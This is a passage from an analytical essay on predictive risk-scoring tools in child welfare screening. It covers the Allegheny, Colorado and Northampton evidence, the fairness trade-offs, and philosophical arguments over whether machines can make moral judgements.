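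Supervisors can override the tool, so the final decision stays with a person. They have done so often, screening out more than a third of the reports that the first version marked for mandatory investigation. But overriding takes more work because it requires a written explanation, so the default still favours an investigation. DHS also withholds the score from the investigators who visit the home. This makes them less likely to find problems because a high score led them to expect some, and it keeps the score from directly influencing the removals it is supposed to predict.

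### What a threshold implies about costs

In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 reported children will be seriously harmed unless the agency steps in. The agency finds 25 of them if it investigates the 100 children with the highest scores, and 35 if it investigates 200. The extra 100 investigations find 10 more children and put 90 families through an investigation they did not need.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. Let p be a child's risk of serious harm if nobody visits, F the cost of a false positive (a needless investigation) and M the cost of a false negative (a missed child). An investigation turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Leaving the family alone has an expected cost of pM. The agency should investigate when

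pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

A child welfare agency should investigate if the risk to a child exceeds the harm of a needless investigation divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of missing a child in danger. If missing a child is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

The extra 100 children have an average risk of 10%, so investigating them means finding 10 endangered children and carrying out 90 needless investigations. An agency that chooses the lower threshold is therefore treating one missed child as at least as bad as nine needless investigations. An official who thinks that finding one child justifies at most five needless investigations should stop at the first 100, where the agency finds one endangered child for every three needless investigations. Over all 200 investigations, the agency finds 35 children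 and carries out 165 needless investigations, or fewer than five for each child found. A report that gave only this average would greatly understate how many needless investigations the lower threshold adds for each extra child found.

The calculation also assumes that an investigation prevents the harm. If investigations succeed only half the time, the extra 100 protect five children and are justified only if the agency considers protecting one child worth at least 18 needless investigations.

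No amount of data can determine F and M. A needless investigation may mean an awkward hour for one family and months of fear for another. A missed child may suffer a broken arm or die. Allegheny set its first mandatory threshold to catch as many as possible of the children involved in deaths and near-deaths. The threshold flagged 24% of reports and caught 60 of the 123 cases tested. But that aim alone can't determine a threshold, because flagging every report would have caught all 123. By stopping at about a quarter of reports, the county limited how many families it would trouble to find one more child. A supervisor also can't apply the formula to a score of 18, because p is the risk of harm and the score is a rank for the risk of removal.

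### Why one score cannot be fair in every sense

Calibration and equal error rates are two natural standards for judging whether a score treats two groups of children fairly. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same risk in both groups. Equal error rates require that safe children be equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both groups, and that endangered children be equally likely to be missed. When harm is more common in one group, a score generally cannot meet both standards.

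Suppose a score has only two bands, high and low, and each group has 100 children.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children who will be harmed | 20 | 40 |
| In the high band | 20, of whom 12 harmed (60%) | 60, of whom 36 harmed (60%) |
| In the low band | 80, of whom 8 harmed (10%) | 40, of whom 4 harmed (10%) |
| Safe children wrongly flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Endangered children missed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

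The score is perfectly calibrated, since "high" means a 60% risk in both groups. But it is four times as likely to wrongly flag a safe child in group B as one in group A, and four times as likely to miss an endangered child in group A as one in group B. A different score that gave group B the same error rates as group A would flag 6 of group B's 60 safe children and 24 of its 40 endangered ones. A high score would then mean an 80% risk in group B (24 of 30) but still 60% in group A, so the score would no longer be calibrated.

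The reason is arithmetical. If b is the share of a group who will be harmed and v is the share of flagged children who will be harmed, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate).

If harm is more common in one group of children than in another, a risk score that has the same false negative rate in both groups, and whose flags are correct equally often in both, must have different false positive rates unless it never flags a safe child.

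Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. Calibration matters to a supervisor who wants a score of 18 to mean the same thing for every family, while a mother who has done nothing wrong and wants to know why families like hers get so many needless visits cares about equal error rates. Using removal as the proxy makes the choice harder in Allegheny, because calibration there means a score predicts removal equally well for Black and white children. If caseworkers have removed Black children too readily, a score calibrated to their decisions will repeat the bias.

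Allegheny County's data show racial differences in scores but don't establish their cause. By the end of 2017, 47% of Black children had received scores of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking* cites Carnegie Mellon research in which the tool flagged two-thirds of Black children for investigation and half of all other children. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that these figures describe the tool working without human input, which it was never designed to do. Their own study finds that racial gaps in screening narrowed after the county adopted the tool. The objection is fair as to what happened to families in Allegheny, but the Carnegie Mellon figures remain relevant to an agency that would follow the scores more closely than the county has.

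### The dispute over the design

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, an organisation of statisticians. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats technical design choices as policy decisions. The ACLU of Florida says more bluntly that the tool's design can make the same people appear more or less in need of investigation, and that the public may then mistake the result for scientific fact.

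In the county's own tests, the designers compared their original formula with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Each method flagged the quarter of cases it scored as riskiest. Among children who later entered foster care, both methods flagged 54%, only the random forest flagged another 24%, and only the original formula flagged another 5%. For 29% of these children, being flagged depended on which method was used.

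Allegheny County DHS responds by pointing to its consultation. It invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to public meetings, and it published the design, which is why critics can argue about these choices in such detail. But the department and its contractors still made the choices.

Another objection is that the tool penalises poverty. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) warns that poor families and communities of colour may be at a disadvantage because the government holds more data about them. A parent who pays privately for therapy does not appear in a database of publicly funded treatment. The county's main answer is that the tool uses only records that screeners could already look up. It adds that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without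 them, so for the other 55% it was not. The county dropped benefit records from the second version because the data had changed since the designers built the model, not because of the objection. That version still uses neighbourhood poverty and whether Medicaid paid for the birth.

Disability raises a related problem. The first version counted Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people on low incomes who are disabled or elderly. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Justice Department lawyers were reportedly considering whether the tool discriminates against disabled people. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both auditing groups, says the tool marks parents with disabilities as "risky" and notes that mental-health records often reveal a disability. The tool's creators defend using such data because it may improve accuracy.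 That defence is weak if the predicted outcome is removal, because caseworkers' prejudice against disabled parents would also make disability a good predictor. The second version dropped benefit records but still counts whether a parent has ever used mental-health services.

The auditors also object that some facts affect the score permanently. HRDAG (2023) quotes their complaint that such predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and offer them no recourse. DHS had said in 2019 that no score is permanent, because scores change with the data, and that state rules eventually delete old reports, which takes a year and 120 days for an unfounded report. This answers the complaint about old reports but not about every predictor. The second version includes whether a parent was ever on juvenile probation, so a mother's probation at fifteen can still affect the score when she is forty.

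Another complaint is that the household-level score makes families "risky by association," as *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes them. When a grandmother moves in to help, her jail record or her son's may count toward the score if the report names them. The county has good reasons for showing the highest score, and these justify looking at every child in the home, but they don't by themselves justify counting every adult's past.

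Before the launch, DHS commissioned an ethical analysis from the philosopher Tim Dare and the social-work scholar Eileen Gambrill, which it published in 2017. Their main argument was that screeners already make mistakes in these decisions, and that a more accurate tool would make fewer, so fewer families would be needlessly suspected and fewer children left unprotected. Dare and Gambrill judged the tool more accurate than the alternatives and concluded that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

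They also considered the feedback problem in predictive policing, where past stops lead to further stops. They thought the hotline was different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and an offer of help, whereas a police stop only exposes someone to punishment. They thought it mattered for consent that the tool scores families only after someone has called with a concern, and not every child at birth. They approved the tool on the condition that the county train its staff, monitor the tool, offer services that work and not use the tool as an excuse to cut resources. They also wanted rules for using information about relatives who were not the main subject of a call.

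DHS accepted the conclusion and most of the conditions. It gave screeners three hours of training and hired outside evaluators. But it said consent and privacy were not relevant concerns because it already had the right to use the data. It also did not propose the rules about relatives that Dare and Gambrill had asked for.

The comparative argument is sound as far as it goes, and critics who compare the tool with a perfect screener have not answered it. Its weak point is the word "accurate", because the first version's tests mainly measured how well it predicted new reports and removals. A tool could be the best available at predicting both and still be only slightly better than a screener at finding children in danger. The contrast with policing is also too generous to the agency. The design papers themselves say that an investigation can harm a family. An investigation can also end in a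 removal, which then enters the records that later scores use. Even if the tool predicts harm better than any alternative available, Dare and Gambrill's argument gives the county no way to decide whether to investigate the 90 safe families in the example in order to find ten more children in danger.

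## The argument from better outcomes and the trials that test it

Accuracy alone does not protect anyone. A model can forecast well and change nothing, because staff ignore it or already know what it tells them. A stronger argument for delegation starts from what happens to children and families once an agency uses the machine:

1. What matters most in these decisions is that fewer children come to harm and that agencies wrongly disturb fewer families.
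2. Agencies that decide with a machine's help do better on both counts.
3. So an agency that refuses the machine leaves children in danger whom it could have protected.

The argument requires only that children and families fare better with the machine than they do now, even if it is biased and understands nothing about children. On this view, refusing to use the machine is also a choice that harms some people.

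The claim about what matters most is plausible if it means that outcomes should carry great weight. Few people would accept more broken bones in exchange for a more dignified procedure. But the claim joins two aims that can conflict, as when a tool finds more endangered children by sending investigators to more homes. Adults also owe children more than good outcomes. A court, for example, owes Sam a hearing. Most defenders of AI systems could accept both points and still say that refusing to use them is very hard to justify if the evidence is good.

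### Whether fewer children come to harm

FREOPP cites a 23% fall in child deaths and near-deaths in Allegheny County, and a fall of about 20% in repeat reports to the hotline, since the county adopted its tool. These figures are weak evidence because much else changes in a county over several years, and deaths are rare. If a county had 25 deaths and near-deaths a year, a 23% fall would mean about six fewer, and a count that small can easily move by five or more by chance. A randomised trial would have given a clearer answer, but the county decided against one, mainly for practical reasons, according to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

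One of Colorado's largest counties did run a trial. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how teams of about six social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The county's tool, like Allegheny's, scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal, but it sets no default decision, and the teams can ignore it.

From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly assigned each household to a group whose children's scores the team could look up or a group whose scores were hidden. A household normally kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so the trial compared having the tool throughout with never having it. When scores were available, the teams wrote them down at least 73% of the time. The researchers linked the 4,681 children in the analysis to statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. These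 records are a great strength of the trial, because an injury that brings a child to hospital does not depend on what a caseworker or judge thinks of the family.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so the result falls just short of the usual 5% standard. The number of children in the worst 1% of an index of harm, which combined several kinds of hospital visit, fell by about two-thirds.

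The January 2025 version put the fall in injury visits at 29% rather than 21%. The figure seems to have changed mainly because the newer analysis uses a wider sample. The earlier analysis covered only the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, so that each could be followed for at least eight months. The researchers had not planned this restriction in advance. The newer analysis adds children reported later, whose records cover only a few months, and the last quarter of children to enter the trial showed no benefit. The county also opened the scores to everyone when the trial ended, which made the comparison less clear for children who entered late. The 21% figure is safer to quote because it does not depend on a choice made after the fact, though it may understate the effect of using the tool for years.

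The trial also had practical problems. A coding error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, so the researchers excluded them. The attempted fix made some large sibling groups more likely to get the score, and the researchers had to correct for this in their analysis. In the trial's favor, the 2025 version found no effect on hospital visits for cancer or COVID, which better screening decisions should not change. The result is promising, but it comes from one county and is near the threshold for statistical significance.

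Surprisingly, teams with the score investigated about the same share of reports as teams without it, roughly 30%, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Instead, they chose differently among children with similar scores. Children the teams did not investigate later came to less harm if the team had seen a score. Since no investigator visited those children after the initial report, the most likely explanation is that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

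The teams' notes suggest why. With a score on the screen, they wrote more about brothers and sisters, about who had custody, and about what was new in the report as opposed to old history. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's past and freed the team to think about the call. They model the team's estimate of a child's risk as

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × what the team sees,

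where γ, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of what the team sees. Suppose the average risk is 10 on some scale, and the signs in a particular case point correctly to 30. A team that trusts those signs only halfway (γ = 0.5) estimates 20 and underrates the danger by 10. If better information raises γ to 0.8, the estimate is 26 and the error falls to 4. A score can therefore improve a decision that nobody bases on the score. In keeping with this, nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion ran past fifteen minutes.

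A second trial took place in Northampton County, in eastern Pennsylvania. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score reduced later reports of maltreatment.

That is encouraging, but a later report is a poorer measure of harm than an injury, because it depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Allegheny stopped predicting repeat reports because high scores "could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect", according to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). This also makes repeat reports a weak test of whether a model protects children. They can also fall because the agency has moved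 children to foster care, away from the parents a neighbour might have reported. In Colorado, repeat reports fell by about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The results of both trials favour the score, but neither trial has yet confirmed the other's main finding.

### Whether agencies wrongly disturb fewer families

Colorado offers the best evidence here as well. The county investigated about as many families with the tool as without it, but investigators recorded an injury for about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score and 6% when it did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely that they found more injuries because they looked harder. A visit can also be justified when there is no injury, since about three-quarters of the reports alleged neglect, which often leaves no mark.

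The Northampton result is harder to interpret. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. The number of placements doesn't show whether the tool protected children who needed to leave home or led the agency to break up families that should have stayed together. A model that predicts removal may also look accurate merely because its scores prompted removals. Allegheny tries to avoid this problem by hiding the score from investigators.

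Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 Allegheny reports, mostly of neglect, from before and after the tool's launch in August 2016. They counted a false negative when the county screened out a report and a child on it entered foster care within six months. They defined false positives in two ways, as investigations with no removal within six months and as investigations that confirmed no allegation. The figures are shares of all reports in each group.

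| | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then foster care | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, no foster care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure improved, most modestly. The largest improvement, in investigations that confirmed nothing, is the hardest to trust because the county had no meaningful definition of confirmed neglect for these reports. The foster-care measures treat every removal as right, so wrongly separating a family after a wrongful investigation does not count as an error.

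The improvement also wasn't uniform. Among the highest-scoring reports, which the county investigates by default, fewer endangered children were missed, but more investigations ended without a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that this trade-off was very probably worthwhile, because a missed child may suffer severe maltreatment and an investigation may bring a family help. They may well be right, but their conclusion depends on their own moral judgement of how to weigh the two outcomes.

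Averages can also hide who bears the errors. Before Allegheny County adopted the tool, it investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with similar allegations, family details and risk scores, the gap was 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about half, or 1.7 points. That estimate uses serious abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison group. It has a wide margin of error and is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

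Most of the narrowing came from the highest-scoring reports, which suggests that the tool mainly led the county to investigate more high-risk white children. That could benefit those children, but it does not mean that the county now spares many Black families a needless visit. The overall screening gap also widened again in later years, though the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

The 2026 paper's estimates are lower than those the county publicises. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* puts the reduction in the gap at 83% for investigations of the highest-risk reports and 73% for removals, compared with 65% and 48% in the 2026 paper. Two of that paper's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract, still work with the county and have interests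 in a data-analytics company. They disclose these ties, which do not make their estimates wrong. But a before-and-after study leaves more room for judgement than a randomised trial, so confirmation by researchers with no stake in the tool would be valuable.

The trials give the argument some support on race. In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. In Colorado, teams without the score investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than others, while teams with it investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. However, the agency's records list only 3.6% of the children in that trial, or about 170, as Black and give no race for 29%. Scores do not appear to have widened racial gaps in these three counties, but none of the studies resolves whether the remaining gaps are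 fair.

### Tools that failed

The favourable results all come from closely related tools. Vaithianathan's group in Auckland built the models for Allegheny and the Colorado county, and Northampton hired the same group in 2021, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021). The Colorado trial was also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Even among these tools, effects vary. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used the fact that, for technical reasons, the case-management system in another large US county made the score available for only some reports. Across about 130,000 observations, they found modest but systematic effects on screening.

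Other governments have had much worse results. Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about 1 billion yen, roughly $6.5 million, on a national tool to help officials decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. This tool was separate from the one that staff in Mie Prefecture had consulted before a girl's death in 2023. In a test on 100 cases, child-welfare officials questioned 62 of the tool's scores, and the agency shelved it in 2025.

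Unlike the Colorado trial, the Japanese test compared the tool's scores with officials' own opinions, so it could never show that the tool was right and the officials were wrong. Still, a tool needs some credibility with the people who use it. Experienced staff who doubt most of its scores will either ignore it or follow it against their better judgement, and the agency had no evidence on outcomes to weigh against their doubts. Japan has not abandoned the idea, and its government put new AI tools out to tender in January 2026.

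In England, What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, tested predictive models with four local authorities and published the results in 2020. On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and about six in ten of their warnings were wrong. None reached the standard the researchers had set in advance. Because serious harm is rare, the false warnings alone need not have ruled the models out. The missed children were a bigger problem, because a low-risk score would have been little evidence that a child was safe.

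These pilots are old and don't show what a model built in 2026 could do. They also tested forecasts rather than decisions. The Colorado teams made better choices without following the score closely, so even a mediocre forecasting model might help. But an agency would need a trial to find out, and the English results gave little reason to run one.

Several US states gave up on predictive tools earlier. The Associated Press reported that Illinois dropped its tool, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using one and California abandoned its plans, both partly because of concerns about racial equity. Agencies seldom run a long trial of a tool they are about to discard, so the published trials probably make predictive tools in general look better than they are. The claim that agencies do better with "a machine" is therefore too broad. There is fair evidence that some agencies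 do better with one well-developed kind of risk score, but a county considering a different product can't rely on that evidence.

### What the outcome measures leave out

Hospital records include fractures, burns and asthma attacks that better care would have prevented, but they omit most of what is wrong in Sam's life. He may never go to an emergency room because of missed dinners or missed school, and his sore teeth would count only if they became an emergency. Since most reports to these agencies concern neglect, a tool could reduce injuries without helping the larger group of children reported for neglect, or help that group greatly without the trial detecting it.

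The reported outcomes don't include what the children thought. A girl whose teacher reports her family may spend weeks afraid that she will have to leave home, and may decide never to tell a teacher anything again. If the investigator finds nothing, she appears in the data as a child with no injury and no removal, just like a child nobody visited. Interviewing children and parents from both arms of a trial some months later would be a simple way to find out whether better-targeted investigations also feel less arbitrary to the families investigated.

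Grimon and Mills explicitly leave the harm of investigation out of their model. They set the harm to a child at the square of the error when the team underrates the risk, and at zero when the team overrates it. In the earlier example, underrating a child's risk by 10 counts as 100 units of harm, underrating it by 4 counts as 16, and overrating it by 10 counts as none, although the model does account for staff time and possible lawsuits. This simplification keeps the mathematics manageable, and it has little effect on the Colorado result because the county carried out about as many investigations in both groups. It would matter far more for a tool that increases investigations or removals, as Northampton's did for placements. A trial that counts only the dangers an agency missed will tend to favour whichever tool makes the agency intervene more.

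The trials are also too short to show whether a child removed in Northampton is better off at eighteen, or whether social workers who have had a score for ten years can still judge a family without one. Grimon and Mills call for longer studies, partly out of concern about the effect on social workers' judgment.

Cost, at least, is not a strong reason to reject the tool. The Colorado tool cost about $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain. The 2025 version of the paper estimates that about 20 fewer children fell into the worst 1% for harm. If each represents a prevented case of maltreatment that would have cost the public at least $62,500, the saving is at least $1.25 million. Some of the children may already have suffered maltreatment, so the true saving could be much smaller, but a quarter of $1.25 million would still cover developing the tool and running it for two years. The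 same money might instead pay for two extra social workers over that time. An agency that can afford only the tool or the workers would need to know which prevents more injuries, but nobody has tested this.

### Whether the results support a machine deciding alone

In all of these studies, an agency gave the tool's score to a person, who made the decision. The Colorado trial had no group in which the tool decided, because state law sometimes requires an investigation when the score is low and forbids one when it is high. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

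They used the children whose teams had no score. Where the team's decision matched the one that the score alone would have led to, they already knew the outcome. Where the team investigated a child who would not have been investigated under the score alone, they assumed that the child would have been just as well off without the visit. Where the team did not investigate a child who would have been investigated under the score alone, they tried a range of guesses about how much a visit would have helped. These assumptions guarantee that the score alone looks at least as good as an unaided team, so the exercise cannot show which of the two is better. Even so, on any realistic guess, children did slightly better with a team that could see the score than with the score alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Using the score alone would also have sent investigators to significantly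 more Hispanic and low-income families than the unaided teams did.

A more modest change would require an investigation whenever a child scores 20. When teams worked without the tool, the children with that score whom they left alone went on to suffer far more harm than average, so the rule might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the children they left alone at 20 fared only slightly worse than average. The teams had already found most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit, so a compulsory rule would mainly have added visits to children who did not need one. The estimate is based on few children, but it does not support taking the choice away from the team.

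A simpler reason this tool could not decide alone is that it uses a family's past records and ignores the new report. If a girl with no history tells her teacher that her stepfather is abusing her sexually, she may well get a low score, and a county that followed the score would leave her with him. The designers and the agency deliberately left out current concerns so that the social workers would know what they had to contribute. Much of the benefit in Colorado seems to have come from that division of work.

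A language model might do better than a risk score, because it could read the caller's account along with the records and might catch details that a tired team overlooks. The trials didn't test such a system, so they don't show that it would fail. Its mistakes could be quite different from those of a risk score.

The argument from outcomes is therefore strongest at the lowest degree of delegation, where the machine informs a person who is free to disagree. For defaults like Allegheny's, the main evidence is a before-and-after study in which supervisors still often overrode the machine. An agency that refuses to use a score like Colorado's may be failing to prevent injuries to some children, and it owes them a good reason. These trials have not found any benefit from letting a machine decide alone.

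## Whether a machine can make a moral judgement

The trials leave open whether a more capable machine could one day decide alone. Some philosophers would object even if it got better results than people do, because they think no machine can make a moral judgement. The claim that a machine can make one might mean any of three things:

1. Matching: the machine's output is what a good judge would say.
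2. Weighing: the machine reaches that output by weighing moral reasons.
3. Agency: the machine is a moral agent, so people can fairly blame it for what it does.

A program could match a good judge's decisions without weighing moral reasons, by finding the most similar case she has decided and copying the result. Someone can also weigh moral reasons without having full agency. A seven-year-old who wonders whether to tell a teacher about her friend's bruises is weighing moral reasons, but few adults would blame her for keeping quiet. Tests that compare language models' answers with people's mostly measure matching, so a good score does not settle whether a model weighs moral reasons or has full agency.

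Suppose that help for Sam, the six-year-old in the earlier example, has failed for a year and a court orders his removal. Imagine three versions of the order, all based on the same evidence. A thoughtful judge reads the whole file, talks to Sam and worries for days about what losing his mother will do to him. A bored judge reads only the summary and signs, as she always does when a child has missed this much school. A language model processes the whole file and produces the same order with a page of sensible reasons. If removal is the right decision, all three orders match what a good judge would decide, so any objection to the machine's order has to rest on how the machine reached it or on what kind of thing the machine is.

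### Rules and examples

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a well-known case against machine judgement in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better engineering could never remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post by the legal philosopher John Danaher, reconstructs their first argument. With its steps spelled out, it runs as follows:

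1. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. Moral judgement therefore needs something more, such as moral perception, imagination or conscious experience.
3. A machine can only follow its programmers' instructions, and it lacks these further capacities.
4. So a machine cannot make a moral judgement.

The first premise goes back to the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. For cases like Sam's, a court might adopt the rule that a child who misses a third of the school year two years running goes into care. But that rule would remove a boy who missed school because he had leukaemia. The court could add an exception for illness, but then it would need another for a girl whose mother kept her at home because of bullying, and it would still have to decide when an illness is a good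 enough excuse. Purves and colleagues note that even philosophers who want morality to have rules, such as Brad Hooker, think that applying them can take sensitivity and imagination.

They leave open what the extra ingredient is. It might be conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They think a programmed machine could have none of these, and cite the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer's instructions could never reproduce the unspoken knowledge people rely on.

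Danaher's main objection is that a machine can learn from examples instead of following a list of moral principles, and language models have since shown that he was right. A model learns patterns from enormous quantities of text, and its developers then train it further on good and bad answers. They may give it written principles as well, but nobody has to foresee the boy with leukaemia for the model to treat his absences differently from Sam's. The model still runs on exact instructions, but these specify how to multiply numbers. They aren't a list of moral rules, just as a complete description of the judge's brain cells wouldn't be. As late as 2025, Khatami wrote in *Ethics for the Age of AI* that machines "operate on predefined rules and patterns". "Predefined rules" is a fair description of Allegheny's screening defaults, but not of a language model. McDowell's argument is a good reason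 to let supervisors override those defaults.

Learning from examples shows only that a machine could match good judges without a rulebook. A system trained on past orders would also pick up the judges' haste and prejudice, as would a risk model that predicts removals. Purves and colleagues can therefore drop the claim about instructions and still argue that the machine lacks the capacities that judgement needs. They say their conclusion, if correct, holds for all future AI. Danaher replies that claims about what AI can never do rest on very uncertain philosophy and tend to turn out false. Both points can be true, because a claim about all possible machines can still be a guess.

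### Whether doing the job of weighing is enough

Functionalists hold that something is a thought, a pain or a decision because of the job it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, a machine weighs moral reasons if something inside it does what weighing does in a person. Each relevant fact has to push the result in the right direction with roughly the right force, and conflicting facts have to combine sensibly.

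An evaluator could test this by editing Sam's file. If page 40 recorded that his mother had stopped drinking in March and that he had since learned to read, the order should change. It should not change if the evaluator altered only his name or the sequence of the documents. The evaluator would also have to check whether the reasons the machine gives are the ones that affected its answer. A language model can write movingly about Sam's bond with his mother even if deleting every mention of that bond would not change its decision.

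The thoughtful judge would pass this test, but the bored judge would fail because she never reached page 40 and would have signed anyway. The machine might pass, and a functionalist would then have to say that it weighed the reasons in Sam's case and the bored judge did not.

Critics could take that result as proof that functionalism leaves something out. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) write that AI systems differ from people in two relevant ways: they do not tire, and they probably have no conscious experience. Not tiring gives the machine an advantage over the bored judge. Its probable lack of conscious experience could count against it in two ways.

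Experience might be a source of knowledge. A judge who went hungry as a child knows something about Sam's evenings that she could not learn from a statute. But most judges never went hungry, and they learn about it from people who did. A language model has also been trained on many such accounts, and an evaluator can test whether it uses them well.

Felt experience might also be part of judging, in which case a being that feels nothing cannot judge, however well it uses information. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, describe as plausible the concern that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions require. Lim (2019) disagrees about emotion, arguing in the debate on autonomous weapons that the capacity for it cannot be the morally relevant difference between people and machines. Lim's view gets some support from the case of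 a judge whose depression has numbed her feelings. She may still reason carefully about Sam, and few people would say that she had made no judgement. But she has had feelings and can remember them, so her case does not show that a being that never felt anything could judge. Editing Sam's file could show a court whether a machine responds to the right facts, but not whether it judges in this fuller sense.

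### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a person about the facts and in carrying out a decision. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. He asks whether anyone should really prefer the soldier. The 2015 paper answers with a second argument, which allows that the machine may choose as well as any person:

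1. An act can be wrong because the one who does it does not do it for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide who lives and who dies, even if it decides correctly.

To support the first premise, they describe a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every rule of war and shoots only legitimate targets, yet something is badly wrong with what he does. They support the second premise with theories on which acting for a reason requires a mental attitude, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of the act, and they think machines have no such attitudes. A functionalist would dispute that, because functionalists define a belief by what it does.

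A family court judge who removes Sam because she despises single mothers wrongs his mother, even if Sam does need to leave. Like the racist, she acts for a bad reason, whereas the machine has no contempt for anybody. If it acts for no reason at all, it is more like a bored judge who signs the order out of habit. She has let Sam down by not reading his file. Still, if the evidence supports the order, it will probably stand, and few people would want a court to send him home just because she was bored. Officials make many decisions this way, and the public accepts them. So a decision can stand even though the person who made it did not weigh the reasons.

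Purves and colleagues answer this well with an example about soldiers. Some sociopaths will always get into an army, but foreseeing that is very different from having a policy of recruiting large numbers of them. Similarly, a court system has to put up with some bored judges, but it would be a scandal to appoint them on purpose. A county that let a machine decide removal orders would be choosing a decision-maker that, according to Purves and colleagues, never acts for the right reasons. The comparison is weaker if the machine gets better results, since nobody would appoint bored judges for their results.

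The county might reply that the machine acts on reasons people supplied. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers a similar idea, that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it. This reply works when the reasons are general. Legislators may have decided, for good reasons, that lost schooling can justify removal. But they never heard of Sam, so their reasons cannot include anything about how he in particular would cope without his mother.

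Under the second argument, a machine's lack of right reasons always counts against using it but can be outweighed, for instance if the machine makes far fewer mistakes. The argument therefore does not support an absolute ban, and someone who accepts it could still favour a machine that protected many more children. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that the whole argument is unsound. Purves and Jenkins, who put forward the argument, later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Michael Skerker. In it they acknowledge that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a person, and they look for the roots of such concerns.

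A related objection concerns what courts owe people like Sam. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that leaving a life-altering decision to AI can degrade the dignity of the person it affects, even if experts agree that the decision is correct. The objection could be true even if machines were excellent at weighing reasons.

### Sparrow's claim that ethics is personal

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks machines cannot be moral because of the nature of moral problems. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in poor health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam types the details into an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that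 night.

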